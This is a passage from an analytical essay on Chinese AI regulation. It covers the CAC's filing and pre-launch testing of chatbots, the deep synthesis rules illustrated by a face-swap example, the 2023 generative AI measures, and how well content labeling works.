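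A company usually starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which the lawyers regarded as largely a formality. If it wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the public, it must then submit a security self-assessment, its terms of service, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts so the provincial office of the CAC can test the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, until they are satisfied. No official document describes these tests, but every insider Bit Wise spoke to expected political and other content controls to be central to them.

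Beyond this outline, the accounts conflict. Some sources said that companies start the second procedure themselves, while others said that companies wait for the CAC to ask. Some believed that provincial offices run the tests, while others believed that these offices only forward documents to Beijing. Several lawyers had heard that the CAC pays outside agencies to do the testing. Bit Wise concluded that the procedures were "poorly formalized and constantly changing", so a company could not count on being treated the same way as another had been three months earlier. In 2026, Pi and colleagues still found no explicit legal basis for the face-to-face part of the review.

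Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who said that many firms now only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that officials had turned registration into something like a license by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's findings support Sheehan's view, at least for services open to the public, because officials can keep those offline. No company formally fails, since it can always revise the model and try again. But the CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many companies gave up. Qian puts the usual wait for a newly developed model at two to five months.

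The workload also changed the procedure. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was struggling to keep up and was considering full reviews only for riskier models. Today a company whose app only calls on a model that has already passed can register with the local office, which is simpler. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing and local offices had registered another 955 apps or functions, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so local registrations have grown faster than full filings.

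The original algorithm registry has a separate count, which Pi and colleagues put at 5,822 entries in November 2025. Nearly 88 percent concerned generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, although the CAC built the registry for recommendation algorithms. The two counts overlap because many products need both filings. They are also an unreliable measure of innovation, since local governments pay companies to file. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from two million to five million yuan between 2023 and 2025.

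In a notice of 9 November 2026, the CAC replaced the original website with a single system for algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain services. The public can search it by company, filing name or number, according to the technology news site ITHome (2026). Earlier, Pi and colleagues had to download batches of Word files and compile them by hand. The CAC did not mention any change to the tests in the notice.

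### Self-policing and learning

The filing requirements fit Drinhausen and Lee's argument that companies police themselves to keep their access to the market. To file, a company must name someone responsible for its algorithm, look for risks and document its countermeasures. A chatbot provider also writes its own list of banned keywords, doing part of the censors' work before any official has seen the model. Companies also police one another, as some app stores now refuse new apps without a filing number.

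The argument is weaker than it looks for recommendation algorithms, however. Douyin was already running when it filed, and the CAC only had to check that its documents were complete. Filing became a condition of market access only when officials began to hold back chatbots. They also began to test the products then, which suggests that they did not trust companies' self-assessments. A written description may no longer have been enough for the CAC because a chatbot can produce a forbidden sentence that nobody has written before, whereas a recommendation algorithm selects from posts that moderators can remove.

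Sheehan and Du suggested another explanation in 2022, that officials used the registry to learn about a technology they did not yet understand. They cited a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to the CAC using metaphors and simplified language. They argued that officials could use even sparse filings to work out what information they lacked and what to ask for next. They compared this to Beijing's early attempts to control social media, which looked clumsy until officials understood the industry well enough to tighten control.

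Later events partly support them. The CAC first asked for short descriptions, then began demanding test questions and trying out models before launch. Pi and colleagues also see the registry as a base on which officials can build further demands. But a longer form doesn't prove that officials understand the answers, and if outside agencies run the tests, much of the expertise may stay with those agencies.

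The registry also tracks changes poorly. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a single entry, and Qian found that only a few developers had ever filed their updates. DeepSeek first appeared on a list in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. Officials knew of the company early, but they could not have learned from its entry what the new model would be able to do.

The regulator can learn more reliably who is in the market. By November 2025, 3,787 companies and other organizations had filed. Three-quarters of them had registered just one algorithm, while Tencent had 33 entries and ByteDance 23. Because the regulator relies on companies to police themselves, it helps to know which ones to call when something goes wrong, even if it does not understand their models.

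## The deep synthesis rules and how Beijing builds one regulation on another

Most entries in the registry concern software that generates content, which the deep synthesis rules regulate in detail. The CAC published a draft of the rules on 28 January 2022. It signed the final text with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security on 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023.

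AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), a full English translation, has 25 articles. Article 23 covers text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes. Its examples include face swapping, voice conversion, music generation, image restoration and question-and-answer programs, so chatbots fell under the rules from the start. The duties apply to the providers who run a service, the "technical supporters" who supply the technology behind it, and users.

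### A face-swapped video from upload to publication

A student in Wuhan wants to put a classmate's face on an actor in a film scene and post the clip on Douyin. The deep synthesis rules place duties on several companies before he opens the face-swapping app. The provider must file with the registry (Article 19). Because the tool edits faces, the provider and its technical supporter must each assess its security or hire a professional body to do so (Article 15). The app store must check the assessment and the filing (Article 13). The provider must then verify the student's identity, for example through his phone or identity card number, before it lets him publish anything (Article 9).

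When he uploads the classmate's photograph, the app must prompt him to tell her and get her separate consent, but it does not have to check that he did (Article 14). By contrast, the provider must review both what he uploads and the finished video, by software or by hand, and keep a database of features that identify illegal and "negative" content (Article 10). Article 6 forbids him and the provider from making fake news or using the service to harm the nation's image.

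The app embeds one label in the video file (Article 16) and adds a visible one because a face swap could mislead the public (Article 17). Nobody may remove either label (Article 18). AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a translation of the measures in force since 1 September 2025, gives the details. The visible label goes on the opening screen or around the player. The embedded label goes in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it, and must include the provider's name or code and a reference number. The student may ask for a copy without the visible label. The provider can agree if its user agreement makes clear that the student must label the video himself, and it must keep a record for at least six months.

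On Douyin the student has to declare that the video is synthetic. Douyin must also check the metadata and add its own notice. If it finds the embedded label, it tells viewers that the content is synthetic. If it finds no label but the student has declared the video synthetic, it says the content may be synthetic. If he has declared nothing but Douyin detects traces of AI, it marks the video as suspected synthetic content.

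The classmate can complain through the app, which must publish its complaint procedure and time limits for answering (Article 12 of the deep synthesis rules). She can also sue under the civil code. Chinese courts have upheld rights under the code against companies that used a person's recorded voice for AI processing without consent or built an AI companion from a celebrity's name and likeness, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026). A lawsuit can do more for her than the reminder did, but she can sue only after the video has been made.

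### How a television clip led to a regulation

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) begins the story in February 2019, when an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another star, Yang Mi, in a clip from a 1994 television series. The clip spread at once and drew so much criticism that he removed it within two days and apologized. In April, a subcommittee of the legislature announced an amendment to the civil code that banned using technology to fake a person's likeness, and said that "some ministries" had asked for an amendment.

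That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and people began to worry about their privacy. In November the CAC and two other bodies issued rules for online audio and video. These required conspicuous labels on fabricated recordings made with deep learning and banned using the technology for fake news. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hasty response to the outcry, since they didn't make clear which apps they covered or what a label should look like.

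The CAC had also asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee, which collected examples of software for making and detecting deepfakes. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee called for rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms.

The final regulation uses the term "deep synthesis" and does not contain the word "deepfake". Tencent, which owns streaming services, a film studio and many games, had proposed the term in a May 2020 report from its research institute. The report called "deepfake" unscientific, said it stigmatized a useful technology, and warned governments against regulating in a hurry. State media had never used "deep synthesis" before the report. Sheehan could not establish how the term reached the drafters, and he thinks the report may have partly backfired. Officials had been concerned mainly with face swapping, and by describing so many other uses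 for the technology, Tencent may have encouraged them to regulate those too, including text.

### Narrow rules, quickly replaced

Sheehan (2023) calls Beijing's method "vertical and iterative" in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. A vertical rule covers one group of applications, whereas the European Union's AI Act tries to cover the whole technology. The method is iterative because when officials find a rule inadequate, they issue another to fill the gaps. They also reuse tools such as the registry, which saves them from designing a new procedure each time. This creates paperwork for companies, some of which had to make more than five filings for a single app.

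| Rule | In force | Reused from earlier rules | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video rules | 1 January 2020 | | Labels on fabricated recordings |
| Recommendation provisions | 1 March 2022 | Three classes of content | Registry; platforms label synthetic content they find unlabeled |
| Deep synthesis rules | 10 January 2023 | Registry, visible labels | Text and virtual scenes, embedded labels, consent prompt |
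| Generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | Registry, both labels | Duties on training data |
| Labeling measures | 1 September 2025 | Scope and label duties of the three rules above | Format of labels, platform checks of metadata |

The rules refer to one another by name. In the translation published by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, Article 19 of the deep synthesis rules requires companies to follow the filing procedure in the recommendation provisions. The 2023 measures refer to the same procedure and adopt the labelling requirements of the deep synthesis rules. The 2025 measures explain how to apply Articles 16 and 17 of the deep synthesis rules in practice. A company with a video generator therefore has to read four texts to learn its duties.

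The deep synthesis rules needed a successor almost immediately. The labels they required help with faked videos but do little about what a chatbot might say, and the rules did not cover services that work offline. The CAC had drafted rules on generative AI by April 2023.

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would start preparing a comprehensive AI law, which Sheehan expected to build on the narrower rules. Three years later the only full drafts were by scholars, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026). The drafts differ on basic questions such as who is liable when AI causes harm. One reverses the burden of proof for providers, while another divides liability among developers, providers, deployers and users according to fault and control.

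The CAC has kept adding to its narrow rules. MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the CAC ordered all platforms to make labeling a compulsory step before anyone publishes a short video. The six label categories include AI-generated material and fictionalized content. Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told ChinaFile that the rules on generative AI are thoughtfully structured but mostly do not anticipate the technology's longer-term effects. This weakness is natural when regulators write each rule in response to the latest scandal or product.

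### What gave way in 2023

The generative AI measures are a good test of Beijing's priorities because the April draft and the July text differ so much. The draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023), required output to be "true and accurate". Companies had to be able to ensure that their training data were accurate, objective and diverse. If a model produced forbidden content, they had three months to train it not to do so again. No developer could have promised all this for a large language model, because such models learn from huge amounts of text and sometimes generate false statements.

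The final text, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires only "effective measures" to improve accuracy and data quality, and drops the three-month deadline. Article 2 exempts research and any use of AI that does not serve the public, so a hospital or factory can use a model internally without following the measures. The CAC also removed its own fine of up to 100,000 yuan, though companies can still face penalties under other laws. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, quoted in Teng (2023), concluded that many of the strictest controls had given way to the aim of promoting development.

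Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS and Vincent Brussee explained the retreat in *China's censors back down on generative AI*, a MERICS comment from August 2023. The CAC had seldom regulated an industry so exposed to international competition. American export controls had made it harder for Chinese developers to buy advanced chips, and the government regarded AI as vital to the economy. Arcesati and Brussee argued that the CAC had to balance censorship against technological development and had listened to industry and public comments.

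The list of signatories fits their explanation. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies also signed the final text, including the state's economic planning commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology. A new signatory can bring its own concerns. Sheehan thinks, for example, that the market regulator probably had a clause on unfair competition added to the recommendation provisions when it became a signatory.

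The final text loosened controls on political content much less. It still requires public chatbots to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans inciting subversion and separatism. It drops two of the draft's requirements, that companies check users' real identities and that models produce nothing likely to upset economic or social order. But the deep synthesis rules, which also cover chatbots, already required identity checks and banned using such services to disturb economic or social order. Because the rules overlap, removing a requirement from one may have no practical effect.

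Officials also restored some strictness through the tests before launch and through technical standards. In October 2023 a Chinese standards body published a draft standard that limited objectionable material to less than 4 percent of each training dataset. On sensitive subjects such as ideology and politics, more than 90 percent of a model's answers had to be acceptable. A company can at least measure itself against these figures, which it could not do with a duty to be "true". Arcesati and Brussee, who wrote before the draft appeared, were right about laboratories and factories, but their title overstates how far the censors retreated from chatbots for the public.

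Some of the changes that benefited industry weakened privacy protections rather than censorship. The draft had forbidden providers to build profiles of users from what they typed into a chatbot. The final measures forbid collecting unnecessary personal information but no longer mention profiling.

### Who shapes the rules

In their 2021 chapter, Drinhausen and Lee describe a system guided from the center, in which companies adapt to what the party wants. Sheehan sees more influence from below, with mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers all shaping the first two regulations. Because the CAC has few technical specialists, it consults outsiders, sometimes more than a hundred on a single regulation, and may ask some of them to draft passages. Xi Jinping does not appear to have directed the work. State media often credit him with such work in other fields but have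 not done so here.

The two accounts agree more than this contrast suggests. In Sheehan's telling, Xi sets the general direction and nobody proposes anything that contradicts his stated wishes. Party concern about online content prompted both regulations and remained central to them. Sheehan also finds that the rules protect citizens from companies but not from the party-state, which is close to what Drinhausen and Lee predicted for privacy law. The central leadership can decide what must be prevented and still let specialists argue about how to prevent it.

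They are harder to reconcile on the role of companies. Tencent supplied the name of one regulation, and AI developers helped get another rewritten within three months. Drinhausen and Lee explain well why such companies obey but say less about how they bargain. In Sheehan's reading, even the Central Committee's 2020 call for rules was partly the CAC's achievement, because the regulator had worked to get its topics onto the party's agenda.

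Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, complicates this picture of lively discussion by attributing the quiet of the debate to control rather than consent. Sheehan's evidence comes mostly from specialists and companies, who could argue about labels and training data because these were technical questions. It does not show that anyone could publicly oppose the party's control of what the software may produce.

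### Whether the labels work

Labels are the part of this system that ordinary people can see. By the first anniversary of the labeling measures, 68 large companies in Beijing had adopted both kinds of label, according to the city's internet regulator. MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026) reported the regulator's count of 597 billion items labeled when software generated them and more than 800 million labeled during distribution. People never publish most of what they generate, so the gap between the two numbers is not itself a sign of failure. Both numbers count only labels that companies applied, so they don't measure how much synthetic content went unlabeled.

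*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study of the labelling measures' first ten months, found that many plainly AI-generated videos on WeChat and Xiaohongshu still had no labels in June 2026. Taking a screenshot or changing the file format can erase the metadata, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible marks. ByteDance's image and video generator Jimeng puts a visible watermark on free users' work but not on paying customers', which makes unmarked output a paid feature. The measures allow this on certain conditions.

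Without metadata or a declaration, a platform has to rely on detection software and human reviewers. The study cites commercial detectors that scored 91 percent on images made entirely by AI but only 55 percent on real images that AI had partly altered. A face swap alters part of a real image, so detectors may be weakest against the technique that prompted the rules. If the student in Wuhan strips the metadata and declares nothing, Douyin may well miss his video.

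Detectors also flag human work by mistake. Users of Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain that platforms have marked their own writing as AI-generated, and some digital artists now livestream themselves at work to prove they drew their pictures. Such mistakes give honest people a reason to learn how to evade detection.

Regulators have responded with more enforcement. In April 2026 the CAC ordered ByteDance to correct labeling failures at Jimeng and the apps Jianying and Maoxiang, according to Invezz's *China flags ByteDance platforms over AI content labelling violations* (2026). The OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that authorities also removed more than 98,000 accounts that had posted unlabeled AI content. These actions probably deter some people, but their scale is modest. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* mentions a two-month campaign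 that cleared 960,000 items of all kinds, but people upload more than 130 million videos to the Chinese internet every day.

The labels work best when the people posting content do not intend to deceive. They show viewers that an advertisement or a cartoon was machine-generated, and they help investigators trace a file if nobody has tampered with it. The mandatory national standard that accompanies the 2025 measures specifies details such as the size of a visible label, but no binding standard sets the share of unlabeled content a platform must catch. Without one, the CAC can punish individual failures but has no common measure of whether Douyin or Xiaohongshu is doing enough.
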